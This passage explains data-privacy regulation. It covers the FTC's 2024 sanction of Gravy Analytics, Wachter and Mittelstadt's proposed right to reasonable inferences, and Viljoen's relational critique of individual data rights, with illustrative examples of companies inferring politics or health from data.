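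Federal regulators can also act after a company has collected or sold data. Radway and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the data company Gravy Analytics in 2024 for collecting and selling people's locations without consent. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data.

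### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people more control over the data they supply than over what companies conclude from it. Someone can correct a wrong address, for example, but may struggle to challenge a prediction that they will not repay a loan.

They proposed a new right covering inferences that are hard to verify, affect important decisions, and are either invasive or potentially damaging to a person's reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

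PRIVA-SEE guessed from how the neighbourhood voted that somebody was a Democrat. That guess would probably fail this test if an employer relied on it. The extra electricity use in Maria's flat would also be a poor reason for an insurer to treat her as ill.

One objection is that "reasonable" is too vague. A company would be the first to assess its own methods and could resist scrutiny by calling them trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss this conflict.

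In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that individual data rights in general miss much of the problem, because companies use data from one group of people to draw conclusions about others. A company could train a model on labelled motion readings that thousands of volunteers had agreed to share, then use it on someone who had agreed to nothing. That person could challenge an inference under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, but would have no say in whether the company built the model.
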